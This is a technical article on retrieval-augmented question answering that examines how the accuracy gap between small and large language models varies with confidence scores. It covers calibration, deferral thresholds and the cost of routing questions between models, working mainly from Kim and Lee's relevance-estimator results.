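# Small and large language models in retrieval-based question answering: how accurate each is at each level of confidence

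## Retrieval, model size and confidence scores

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which a search step finds text on the subject and adds it to a language model's prompt. The model then reads both the question and the text and writes an answer. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis et al., 2020), which described the method as combining two kinds of memory. "Parametric" memory consists of the facts that a model learns in training and stores in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The other kind is stored outside the model, in this paper as a searchable index of Wikipedia.

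A model with more parameters stores more facts but needs more computation for each word it generates. If the facts can be retrieved from an outside collection, a small model may answer many questions as well as a large one. It is hard to know which questions those are, and whether a confidence score can identify them. To examine this, *RE-RAG* (Kim and Lee, 2024) plots the accuracy of models of several sizes against a confidence score for the retrieved text.

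### One question, answered twice

*AB-RAG* (Kamthan, 2026) uses the example question "Of which African country is Niamey the capital?" The system needs a collection to search, usually Wikipedia for factual questions. *The Power of Noise* (2024) follows the common practice of splitting every article into 100-word passages, which yields about 21 million passages.

A retriever searches this collection and returns a few dozen candidate passages. Sparse retrievers, of which BM25 is the standard, score a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving more weight to rare words such as "Niamey". Dense retrievers turn the question and each passage into vectors and return the passages whose vectors lie closest, so they can find a passage that describes Niamey as a "seat of government" without using the word "capital". Both are fast but somewhat rough, so a second model, the reranker, reads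 the question alongside each candidate and puts the candidates in a better order. The reranker is too slow to run on 21 million passages but manageable on a hundred. On one standard test, Kim and Lee's retriever put a passage with the answer in first place for 49.4% of questions, and their reranker raised that to 61.9%.

The top few passages then go into the prompt of the reader, the language model that writes the answer. If one of them contains the fact that Niamey is the capital of Niger, the reader only has to find the name and copy it.

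In closed-book answering, the reader gets only the question, perhaps with an instruction to answer "using your own knowledge only", as in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026). The term goes back to *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020), which used the task to measure how many facts a model's parameters hold. The reader can still write "Niger" if training left the link between Niamey and Niger in its parameters, but otherwise it will most likely write some other country.

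Two sets of questions recur in this research. Natural Questions consists of real Google queries, each paired with a Wikipedia article in which annotators marked a short answer where they found one (*ReQA*, 2019). Most retrieval experiments use an "open" version that withholds the article, so the system has to find the text itself. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) gathered 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts, with about six evidence documents for each.

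### What counts as small

Researchers disagree on how large a small language model can be. Kim and Lee count models of up to 2 billion parameters as small and models of 7 billion or more as large, so Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, counts as large. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), a study of biomedical questions, lists the closely related Llama 3.1 8B among its smaller models and compares it with models of around 70 billion. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, calls models of 0.5 to 14 billion small. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, pair small models of 1 to 1.7 billion with large ones of only 3 to 4 billion. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models ranging from 30 million to 3 billion.

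Here, a small model has roughly 0.2 to 8 billion parameters and a large one has 14 billion or more. Both models in each of Hossen and colleagues' pairs are small by this definition, so their results compare small models with each other.

Parameter count is a crude measure of a model's ability because training methods improve. With the same reranker and number of passages, Kim and Lee got slightly better scores from Llama 3 8B than from the older Llama 2 70B on both Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Comparing models from the same family and generation best isolates the effect of size.

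Within a family, larger models fairly consistently answer more questions correctly without retrieval. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested models on a mixture of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the latter requiring facts from more than one passage. Without retrieval, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered 9.0% correctly at 1.5 billion parameters and 18.5% at 7 billion, while a 360-million-parameter model from another family answered 1.3%. *Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) measured accuracy on TriviaQA of 54.1% for Qwen3-8B and 68.2% for Qwen3-32B. *NanoKnow* (2026) found the same upward trend in a family of small research models. It also found that the relative benefit of giving models a passage containing the answer shrank as the models grew.

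### Marking the answers

All of these percentages depend on the rule used to mark answers. Exact match, the strictest rule in common use, lower-cases the answer, removes punctuation and articles, and accepts the result only if it is identical to a reference answer. The reference answer to the Niamey question is "Niger", so exact match rejects "Niamey is the capital of Niger". A looser rule accepts any answer that contains the reference string. Kim and Lee report it alongside exact match, and Dong and colleagues use it as their main measure. This rule accepts the full sentence, but it also accepts a list of five countries that includes Niger, and it would accept "Nigeria" if the program doesn't check for whole words.

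Answer length affects exact match scores, and it varies between models. Kamthan measured 33.0% exact match on HotpotQA for Claude Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, and 45.0% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Kamthan warned against reading these scores as a ranking, because Haiku tended to write answers like "Wichita, Kansas" where the reference was "Wichita".

In Dong and colleagues' closed-book results on Natural Questions, Qwen3-32B beats Qwen3-8B, a model a quarter of its size, by 11 points under the looser rule (34.8% to 23.7%). The two models are level under F1 (0.264 and 0.266), which measures word overlap with the reference and penalises extra words. The looser rule is probably more accurate, since a correct answer inside a longer sentence is still correct, but longer answers are also more likely to contain the right string by accident. Any claim that a small model has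 caught up with a large one therefore needs checking against the marking rule.

### Whose confidence

"Confidence" covers several quantities in this literature, and they come from different models at different moments.

Context confidence is a score for how likely the retrieved text is to contain the answer. The reader has no part in it. In Kim and Lee's system a separate model of 220 or 770 million parameters, the relevance estimator, reads the question with a single passage and assigns probabilities to the words "true" and "false". The passage's score is

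P(true) / (P(true) + P(false)),

and the confidence of the whole set of passages is the highest score in it. One passage at 0.95 among twenty-four at 0.10 gives the set a confidence of 0.95. The score is ready after the search and before any reader has run. It costs one pass of the estimator per passage, which in their set-up means a hundred passes of a small model for each question. Kim and Lee had no labels for which passages were useful, so they trained the estimator on the probability that a small reader gave to the correct answer with each passage in front of it. The score may therefore lean a little towards passages that small readers can use.

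Answer confidence is specific to one model and one answer. The most direct way to measure it uses token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each one. Dong and colleagues average the logarithms of these probabilities over the answer, because multiplying the probabilities would give long answers low scores just for being long. For a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the average converts back to a probability of about 0.85. For multiple-choice questions, Hossen and colleagues use the margin between the two most probable options, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 give a margin of 0.3.

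These numbers are available only after the reader has answered. They add almost no time if the system would generate that answer anyway. But when the system generates a closed-book answer only to decide whether to search, all the time spent answering is extra. Dong and colleagues put that time at 107 milliseconds per TriviaQA question for the 8-billion-parameter reader and 394 for the 32-billion one, while they allow 18 milliseconds for fetching a passage.

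Many commercial services hide token probabilities. The usual substitute is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and count how often the answers agree. Kamthan draws three samples, so every answer takes three calls. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, draws five and argues that models under 3 billion parameters need this method even when their probabilities are visible. In 32 of 35 tests, their token-level uncertainty was close to zero whether the answer was right or wrong. That result is questionable, because a model that gives its answer a probability above 0.999 should return the same answer almost every time, yet in one of Mudgal's examples five samples produced four different letters. Either the calculation missed some of the uncertainty or the sampled answers differed from the scored one in some other way.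 Each test also had only 20 to 50 questions.

Finally, a model can state how sure it is in its reply. Shen asks for an answer letter and a whole number for confidence, which he divides by 100. This method works through any text interface and adds a few tokens to the reply. Very small models sometimes fail to supply the number. Llama 3.2 1B gave a usable one in only 71.6% of its replies, while the other ten models Shen tested each did so in more than 99%. The procedure doesn't tie the stated number to the token probabilities, so the two can differ for the same answer.

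### Ten invented answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions with these confidences, in descending order:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Marked | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong |

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. To check it, split the table at 0.80. The upper five answers have an average confidence of 0.92, and four of them are right, so confidence overshoots accuracy by 0.12. The lower five average 0.60 with two right, an overshoot of 0.20. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these distances, weighted by the size of each group:

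ECE = 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.16.

The result depends on how the answers are grouped. Shen uses ten bands of equal width. Grouped that way, the same ten answers give an ECE of 0.28, because a band with a single answer can only be 0% or 100% right. ECE figures from small samples therefore warrant some caution.

Discrimination is a separate property that measures how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The table has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 17 of them. That share, 17/24 or 0.71, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Chance would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

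A score can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, and correcting its calibration does not improve its discrimination. Multiplying every confidence in the table by 1.25 and subtracting 0.35 brings the average of the upper five to 0.80 and that of the lower five to 0.40, so the ECE over the same two groups is exactly zero. But the order has not changed, so the AUROC is still 0.71, and answer 3, which is wrong, still ranks above four right ones. Shen proves that the same holds for every recalibration that preserves order, and Dong and colleagues found that calibrating their scores changed none of their system's retrieval decisions in the 50 cases they checked. With calibrated scores, though, an operator who sets a threshold at 0.9 knows roughly what accuracy to expect there.

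Coverage is the share of questions whose confidence is above the chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, coverage is 50% and 80% of the covered answers are right, compared with 60% of all ten answers. Raising the threshold reduces coverage and usually improves accuracy, but not always. At 0.91, only three answers remain, and accuracy drops to 67% because one of them, answer 3, is wrong.

### The reliability gap

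The reliability gap is the large model's accuracy minus the small model's accuracy at a given level of confidence. If the large model answers 85% of questions correctly at confidence 0.9 and the small model answers 82% correctly, the gap is 3 points. The gap may be 30 points at confidence 0.3, and an average over the whole test would not show either figure.

The definition does not specify whose confidence is used to sort the questions. One option is a score common to both models. This can be context confidence, if both models receive the same passages, or one model's answer confidence. Hossen and colleagues, for example, rank questions by the small model's margin and then compare both models' answers on those questions. The other option is to sort each model's answers by that model's own score. The small and large models then generally reach 0.9 on different sets of questions, so a gap of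 zero supports a different conclusion than it would under a common score.

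## The experiment that compared model sizes by the relevance of the retrieved text

The idea that small and large readers converge in accuracy at high confidence comes from a side result in a paper that Kim and Lee presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2024. They mainly wanted to show that a better relevance score improves retrieval-augmented answers, and their comparison of model sizes takes up one figure, one table and a few sentences. The comparison sorts questions by context confidence, so both readers answer the same questions at every level.

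### How the relevance estimator learns

The estimator is a T5 model, an older Google design that reads a text and writes a short output. It is trained on questions, their correct answers and 20 retrieved passages per question. It learns from a reader model, trained alongside it, which passages help.

Given the Niamey question with each of three passages in turn, the reader might assign the correct answer, "Niger", a probability of 0.60 with the first passage, 0.15 with the second and 0.05 with the third. Dividing each probability by their sum gives shares of 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. The estimator gives each passage a score s, the normalised probability of "true". It converts each score to odds, s / (1 − s), and divides them by the sum of all the odds to get its own shares. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 become odds of 9, 1 and 0.11, and then shares of 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01. Training moves the estimator's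 shares towards the reader's by reducing the KL divergence between them, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The training objective has two further terms. One rewards both models for making the correct answer likely, and the other penalises the estimator for giving probability to any word other than "true" and "false".

The system also uses the shares when it answers a question. The reader answers from each passage separately, and the system adds up each answer's probabilities, weighted by the passages' shares. If the reader gives "Niger" a probability of 0.8 with the first passage, whose share is 0.89, that passage contributes 0.89 × 0.8 = 0.71 to the total for "Niger". A wrong answer from the third passage can contribute at most 0.01. When one passage scores far above the rest, the reader only has to find a name in a short text, because the estimator has already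 done the harder task of choosing the text. This probably helps small readers more than large ones.

These scores are an odd measure of confidence because training depends only on the shares. If none of the three passages had helped, and the reader had given "Niger" probabilities of 0.006, 0.0015 and 0.0005, the target shares would have been the same. So the objective never directly trains the estimator to give low scores to every passage in a bad set, although context confidence is supposed to detect bad sets. The estimator seems to learn this anyway, probably because it processes each passage separately and can't compare it with the other nineteen.

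The absolute values of the scores are still somewhat arbitrary, so a context confidence of 0.9 does not mean there is a 90% chance that the passages contain the answer. In Kim and Lee's tests, passages that did contain the answer scored an average of 0.435 on Natural Questions and 0.561 on TriviaQA.

Taking the highest score as the confidence of the whole set is another weakness, because one mistake is enough to put a bad set in the top band. For the question "how many strong verbs are there in german", the search returned a passage about the seven classes of Germanic strong verbs. The estimator scored it at 0.949, although the reference answer is "more than 200" and the passage gives no count of verbs. *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026), a study of 11 retrievers on 28 datasets, reports that an irrelevant document can also get a high raw retrieval score, and that a large gap between the top document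 and the others is a better sign that the search succeeded. That study used questions that need reasoning and scores taken straight from the retriever, so it applies only loosely to a trained estimator.

### Accuracy at each level of context confidence

Kim and Lee sorted the test questions into ten bands of context confidence, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1.0. For each band, they plotted the accuracy of Llama 3 8B with retrieval, Llama 3 70B with retrieval, and Llama 3 70B closed-book. (The legend labels the smaller model "7B", but Llama 3 has no model of that size.) On TriviaQA, the two models with retrieval are about equally accurate at high context confidence, and the difference in accuracy grows as confidence falls.

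This is probably because both readers can copy an answer from a good passage, but without one they must rely on what they learned in training, where the 70B model has the advantage.

The paper has no table of values for the ten bands, and its text claims similar accuracy at high confidence only for TriviaQA. The Natural Questions plot has the same three curves, but its accuracy axis ends at 0.7 instead of 0.9. So even with apparently good passages, the models get roughly three in ten Natural Questions items wrong, or at least exact match counts them as wrong. For "who played mark on the show the rifleman", a passage with a score of 0.987 names Johnny Crawford, but the reference answer is "John Ernest Crawford", so exact match would reject the name in the passage. Cases like this lower both models' scores and can hide a real difference between them.

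The smaller model in the plot has 8 billion parameters, so the curves don't show how a 1-billion-parameter reader would perform. Extrapolating to that size would be risky, since Pandey found that readers with 7 billion parameters or fewer often fail even when the passage is certain to contain the answer.

### Replying "unanswerable"

The paper tests two ways of using a low score. The first is for the system to reply "unanswerable" when context confidence is below a threshold. Here the readers were the authors' own T5 models, fine-tuned (trained further) on each dataset. The authors tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 on separate development questions and kept the one that best detected sets of 25 passages with no correct answer in them. They also ran the test with the retriever's own score, the cosine similarity between the question and passage vectors. These are the results for the 770-million-parameter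 version:

| Dataset | Score used | Accuracy when the passages contain the answer, before → after | Share of answerless sets detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Relevance estimator | 61.5 → 57.9 | 45.9% |
| Natural Questions | Cosine similarity | 61.5 → 34.9 | 71.3% |
| TriviaQA | Relevance estimator | 80.4 → 77.9 | 39.0% |
| TriviaQA | Cosine similarity | 80.4 → 51.6 | 62.7% |

The estimator fails to detect more than half of the passage sets that lack an answer, but it lowers the score by only 2.5 to 3.6 points on questions that the passages can answer. Cosine similarity detects more of the sets that lack an answer, but it lowers the score on answerable questions by more than 26 points.

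Of 1,000 questions in Natural Questions, roughly 130 have no answer in their 25 passages, judging by the paper's retrieval figures. The estimator detects about 60 of them. Only 38.3% of its refusals are for such questions, so it must refuse about 156 questions in all. These refusals lose about 31 answers that the reader would have got right and avoid about 125 wrong ones, which is a good trade for most purposes. With cosine similarity, the system would refuse more than 400 questions and lose about 230 right answers.

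Kim and Lee acknowledge that "unanswerable" is the wrong word for many of these questions, because a model may be able to answer from its parameters when the passages are useless.

### Falling back on the largest model's memory

The second use, which they call a mixed strategy, takes advantage of this. At a context confidence of 0.7 or more, the reader answers from the passages. Below 0.7, the system ignores the passages and the largest model in the family answers closed-book. This is a form of deferral, and it raises accuracy only if the closed-book model does better on the deferred questions than the reader would have done. These are the exact-match scores before and after the change:

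| Reader with retrieval | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 49.6 → 49.8 | 73.0 → 75.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 50.8 → 50.8 | 75.5 → 76.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.2 → 45.9 | 68.0 → 69.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 48.0 → 46.9 | 72.4 → 72.9 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 49.3 → 49.3 | 72.6 → 73.6 |

On TriviaQA, the 8B reader gains 2.4 points with the mixture and scores almost as high as the 70B reader that uses retrieval on every question. However, the mixture scores only 0.3 points higher than the 70B model answering every question from memory, which scores 75.1. That difference is about 34 of the 11,313 test questions.

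On Natural Questions, the 70B model alone scores 41.3, and the mixture scores 8.5 points higher. Giving the 8B reader passages accounts for 8.3 of those points, and deferring to the 70B model adds only 0.2. Llama 2 70B scores 31.1 without passages, and deferring to it lowers the scores on this dataset.

The reason to use the mixture on TriviaQA is therefore to save computation, which depends mostly on the share of questions that go to the 70B model. The paper omits that share, but the refusal test allows an estimate because it uses the same score and chooses the threshold in the same way. The calculation above put 156 in 1,000 Natural Questions, or about 16%, below the threshold (about 22% with the smaller, 220-million-parameter estimator). The same steps suggest that the 70B model would run on about 12% of TriviaQA questions.

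Calling the large model less often does not necessarily reduce computation. The computation needed to read a prompt is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The 8B model reads about 1,300 tokens when given ten 100-word passages, while the 70B model in closed-book mode might read 30. The 8B model therefore does about five times as much arithmetic per question, before adding the estimator's hundred passes. It still needs far less memory, which often limits what hardware can run a model.

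If the large model can answer most questions from memory, it may make more sense to try that before searching. In *BalanceRAG* (2026), the model first answers closed-book, and the system searches only if that answer is too uncertain. If the second answer is also too uncertain, the system declines to answer. However, because the system relies on answer confidence, it has to generate an answer before it can decide whether to search.

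### The gap on either side of the threshold

The mixed-strategy results also give rough numbers for the curves. Below 0.7, the Llama 3 8B and 70B mixtures return the same closed-book answer from the 70B model, so any difference between their final scores comes from questions at 0.7 or above. On TriviaQA the difference is 76.7 − 75.4 = 1.3 points. It was 2.5 points before the switch to closed-book answers below 0.7, so the other 1.2 points came from questions in that range.

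Those 1.2 points come from only about 12% of the questions, which means that the gap on these questions is about 1.2 / 0.12 = 10 points. On the remaining 88% it is 1.3 / 0.88, or about 1.5 points. The same calculation works for Llama 2, and for Natural Questions with a share of 16%:

| Readers compared | Dataset | Gap overall | Gap at 0.7 or above | Gap below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | TriviaQA | 2.5 | about 1.5 | about 10 |
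| Llama 3 8B and 70B | Natural Questions | 1.2 | about 1.2 | about 1 |
| Llama 2 7B and 70B | TriviaQA | 4.4 | about 4 | about 7 |
| Llama 2 7B and 70B | Natural Questions | 1.8 | about 1.2 | about 5 |

The Llama 3 result on TriviaQA supports the published description well, but the other results are more mixed. At high context confidence, Llama 2 7B is still about 4 points less accurate than the larger Llama 2 model, so the two do not have "similar accuracy". For Llama 3 on Natural Questions, the gap is small at every confidence level and shows no sign of narrowing as confidence rises.

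These figures are estimates, and those below the threshold are the least certain. The published scores have one decimal place, and rounding alone could put the Llama 3 gap below the 0.7 threshold on Natural Questions anywhere from zero to about 3 points. If the smaller estimator produced the scores, the Llama 2 gap there would be closer to 4 points than 5. Each figure also averages over everything on its side of the threshold, so the gap between the readers may be smaller in the top band than the table suggests.

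Some of the differences could also be due to chance, and the paper gives neither confidence intervals nor the number of questions in each band. If exactly one of two readers is right on a tenth of all questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 1 point for the 3,610 Natural Questions and 0.6 points for TriviaQA. On that assumption, the remaining 1.3-point gap between the Llama 3 mixtures on TriviaQA is probably real, while the 1.0-point gap on Natural Questions could be noise.

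### Weaknesses in the design

The readers also differ in training, which is the most serious problem for a claim about size. Kim and Lee fine-tuned their T5 readers on each dataset, but not the Llama models or ChatGPT. On Natural Questions, their 770-million-parameter T5 reader scores 54.0, ahead of Llama 3 70B with retrieval at 50.8. Even the 223-million-parameter reader, at 49.9, is level with Llama 3 8B. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 70B scores higher than the larger T5 reader, 75.5 to 70.2.

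Fine-tuning teaches a reader model to find answers in passages and to word them as the dataset does, which raises its exact-match score. The two effects are hard to separate, but on Natural Questions they together outweigh a ninetyfold difference in parameters. The curves compare two Llama 3 models, neither fine-tuned for the task, so task-specific fine-tuning can't explain the gap between them. The curves don't show how large the gap would be if both models were fine-tuned.

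The results also depend heavily on the quality of the score. When the retriever's ranking and cosine similarity replaced the estimator, the Llama 3 8B mixture reached only 66.9 on TriviaQA. Deferral added 9.3 points to the reader's initial 57.6, but the mixture remained 8.2 points below the 70B model answering everything from memory, so an operator would have done better to skip retrieval. A large gain from deferral can simply mean that the small reader had poor passages.

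Cosine similarity is a weak baseline, and the estimator had the advantage of training on questions from the same dataset as the test. The paper also reports results without that advantage. With an estimator trained only on Natural Questions, Llama 3 8B scored 70.3 on TriviaQA, down from 73.0. With one trained only on TriviaQA, its score on Natural Questions fell much further, from 49.6 to 42.1. These figures measure the effect on passage ranking, and the paper doesn't include confidence curves for estimators trained on a different dataset. A threshold of 0.7 might well mean something different on a company's internal documents.

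The threshold is a compromise because it was chosen to detect passage sets without an answer, whereas the mixture has to select the model more likely to be right. These goals differ when the passages lack the answer and the large model doesn't store it either, or when the passages contain the answer but the small reader can't extract it. A threshold tuned to the mixture's accuracy might have produced larger gains.

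Finally, all of this applies to questions that a single passage can answer. The authors say they have not sufficiently tested questions that combine facts from several passages. Their confidence score seems poorly suited to such questions, because one excellent passage gives the whole set of passages a high score even if another necessary fact is missing.

### Evidence from other models

No published study appears to have repeated the curves on newer models. The closest test of the same idea is in *SkewRoute* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which uses retrieval scores to choose between a small and a large reader. Its system searches a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form "Niger, capital, Niamey", and either reader gets the 100 best-scoring facts. The choice of reader depends on how the scores are distributed rather than on the highest score. A question goes to the small reader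 if a few facts hold most of the total score, because it is probably simple, and to the large reader if the scores are spread evenly, because it probably needs several facts.

On WebQSP, a set of questions that need one or two facts, Qwen2.5 7B put a correct answer first for 77.5% of questions and Qwen2.5 72B for 80.8%. Wang and colleagues matched the larger model's score while sending it only half of the questions. The 7B model must have been about as accurate as the 72B model on the half it answered, and nearly 7 points less accurate on the other half. The pattern was the same on TriviaQA, with different models and a different kind of collection. The gap between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B was wider, at 5.6 points, and the method helped less with those models.

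In *Sufficient Context*, by contrast, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that weaker models still did worse than stronger ones when the retrieved text contained enough information to answer the question. They had a large model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judge whether the text was sufficient, and its judgements agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 test cases. They then compared models separately on questions with sufficient and insufficient text. With sufficient text, the stronger models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) did very well, while weaker ones such as Gemma 2 27B often gave a wrong answer or declined to answer.

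The difference may come from the questions. Two of the three datasets that Joren and colleagues used include questions that require the reader to combine facts from several texts rather than copy a name. "Sufficient" is also a yes-or-no label, so it can't show whether the gap narrows within the sufficient group. Gemma 2 27B counts as a large model here, so its failures suggest that parameter count poorly predicts how well a reader uses text.

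*Less LLM, More Documents* (2025) reports TriviaQA scores for newer readers with retrieval, but not by level of confidence. With the smallest document collection, exact match was 37.2% for the 0.6-billion-parameter reader, 59.8% at 4 billion, 62.9% at 8 billion and 66.6% at 14 billion. With a collection twelve times as large, the gap between the 8-billion and 14-billion readers fell from 3.7 points to 2.0, which fits the idea that better passages help smaller readers more. The 0.6-billion reader improved to about 49% but was still 26 points behind the largest.

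## What follows mathematically from a confidence threshold

Both models' accuracy and the number of questions at each level of confidence are enough to calculate how much a threshold would help, without running another experiment. A few short proofs also establish limits on what any threshold can achieve.

### The overall gap is a weighted average

Suppose a small and a large reader answer the same 1,000 questions from the same passages, and the questions fall into three groups by context confidence. All the figures are invented.

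| Context confidence | Questions | Small model right | Large model right | Gap | Contribution to the overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 90% | 91% | 1 point | 0.6 points |
| Middle | 250 | 60% | 68% | 8 points | 2.0 points |
| Low | 150 | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 4.5 points |
| All | 1,000 | 72.0% | 79.1% | 7.1 points | 7.1 points |

Both models answer the same questions in each group, so the overall gap is the average of the three groups' gaps, weighted by each group's share of the questions: 0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.15 × 30 = 7.1. The low group has 15% of the questions and accounts for 63% of the overall gap.

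The weights depend on the search as much as on the models. With a poorer collection, the groups might contain 300, 250 and 450 questions. The same models, with the same accuracy in each group, would then have an overall gap of 15.8 points.

The sum has a second part when each model's own answer confidence sorts its answers, because the two models then have different shares of answers at each level. Write p and q for the small and large models' shares at a given level, and a and A for their accuracies there. Adding over all levels,

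overall gap = Σ q(A − a) + Σ (q − p)a.

Multiplying out the brackets confirms this, since the two qa terms cancel. The first sum measures differences in accuracy at the same confidence, and the second measures differences in coverage. Under a common score, p equals q, so only the first sum remains.

### Two meanings of "small matches large"

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines perfect calibration as confidence equal to accuracy at every level. Two perfectly calibrated models of any size are therefore both right 95% of the time at a confidence of 0.95. The first sum is then zero, and the entire gap comes from coverage.

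For example, a small model might give 40% of its answers a confidence of 0.95 and the rest 0.45, while a large model gives 80% of its answers 0.95 and the rest 0.45. If both are perfectly calibrated, the small model is right on 65% of all questions and the large one on 85%. The two models are equally accurate at each level of confidence, but the large model is 20 percentage points more accurate overall because more of its answers have a confidence of 0.95.

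When each model has its own confidence score, "the small model matches the large one at high confidence" means that the two are equally well calibrated there, so an operator can trust a 0.95 from either model equally. Even so, the large model might be right on 99% of the questions where the small one reports 0.95. When both models' answers are sorted by a common score, the statement means that they are about equally accurate on the same questions, and a gap near zero means that sending those questions to the large model would gain almost nothing. Kim and Lee's curves support a claim of the second kind.

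Two perfectly calibrated models can differ in accuracy within the same confidence band if the band is wide. In a band from 0.9 to 1.0, for example, one model's answers may cluster at 0.91 and the other's at 0.99, which produces an accuracy gap of 8 points.

### Easy questions can produce a match

Even under a common score, a match doesn't show that retrieval made up for the small model's size, because the questions may have been easy enough for both models.

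A formula from educational testing, the Rasch model, shows how difficulty alone can close the gap. It assigns each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and puts the probability of a right answer at 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)). *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) applies it with language models as the test-takers. If the small model has ability 1 and the large one has ability 2, their accuracies are:

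| Difficulty of the question | Small model | Large model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (very easy) | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 points |
| 1 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 6 (very hard) | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 points |

The gap nearly closes at both ends, and retrieval plays no part in it. (At the easy end the small model still makes 2.7 times as many errors, which may matter if errors are expensive.)

High context confidence probably favours easy questions, because well-known facts appear in more passages and are easier to find. One could check this by running the small model closed-book on the questions in the top band. If it does nearly as well without passages, the match comes from easy questions. Kim and Lee plotted a closed-book curve only for the 70B model, so their figure can't be used to check this for the 8B model.

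### What deferral costs

The table covers the same 1,000 questions, with a call to the small model costing 1 unit and a call to the large model costing 10. It leaves out the cost of searching, which is the same under every policy, and the cost of computing the score.

| Policy | Accuracy | Cost per question, deciding before the small model answers | Cost per question, deciding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
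| Small model for everything | 72.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Large model for the low group | 76.5% | 2.35 | 2.50 |
| Large model for the low and middle groups | 78.5% | 4.60 | 5.00 |
| Large model for everything | 79.1% | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Deferring the low-confidence group closes 63% of the gap with 15% of the large-model calls. A deferred question uses 10 units if the system defers based on context confidence, and 11 if it defers based on the small model's answer confidence.

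The difference is small here because the small model is so cheap. In general, running the small model first costs less than using the large model alone only if the system defers less than 1 − (small cost / large cost) of the questions. That limit is 90% in the example, but it would be 50% if the large model cost only twice as much as the small one. The same arithmetic applies when a system generates a closed-book answer only to decide whether to search. In one of Dong and colleagues' settings, generating that answer took 141 milliseconds and retrieving and reading a passage took 166, so the system had to skip the search for more than about 85% of questions to save any time.

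Each additional right answer also costs much more in the later groups. If the decision to defer comes before the small model answers, each deferral costs 9 extra units, which works out to 30 units per additional right answer in the low group, 112.5 in the middle group and 900 in the high group.

### The deferral rule

These prices suggest the general rule, which Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*: defer a question when

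P(large model right) − P(small model right) > c,

where c is the extra cost of the large model, expressed in units of accuracy. If a right answer is worth 100 units, an extra cost of 9 units gives c = 0.09. The low group, with an expected gain of 0.30, is worth deferring, and the middle group, at 0.08, just misses. The proof is short. Each question adds its own gain and cost to the total, independently of the others, so the best policy defers exactly those questions whose gain is larger than the cost.

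When the number of large-model calls is fixed, rather than each call having a price, the best policy defers the questions with the largest expected gains. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Signed Rescue Routing* by showing that if a policy defers one question and leaves another with a larger expected gain to the small model, swapping the two can't lower expected accuracy. They write the gain as the probability of a rescue, where the large model corrects the small one, minus the probability of harm, where it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. This equals the difference in the rule above because the probability that both models are right cancels out.

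The small model's low confidence indicates only its own accuracy, which is one of the two terms in this difference. Suppose the low group of 150 consists of 60 questions about well-known facts that the search missed and 90 about obscure ones. The small model gets 20% of each set right. The large model gets 95% of the well-known facts right from memory but only 20% of the obscure ones, which averages to the 50% in the table. All 45 additional right answers come from the 60 questions about well-known facts. Deferring the other 90 wastes 90 calls to the large model, and the small model's confidence can't separate the two sets if it is equally unsure about both. Context confidence has the same limitation because a score for the passages doesn't measure what the large model remembers.

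Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the small model's confidence is sufficient when it ranks questions in the same order as the difference between the models. This holds, for instance, if the large model is equally accurate on every question. They identify three situations where confidence can fail. The large model may be a specialist, strong on some questions and weak on others, as in the split above. The reference answers may be wrong, so that both models' answers are marked wrong and the call to the large model is wasted. The questions in use may also differ from those in training, which makes the confidence scores unreliable.

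Shared failures are common in practice. On a multilingual reasoning test, Hossen and colleagues found that larger models corrected smaller ones on 15 to 18% of questions, but low confidence identified those questions hardly better than chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, especially if both are accurate overall. Agreement between a small and a large model is therefore weaker evidence of a right answer than it seems.

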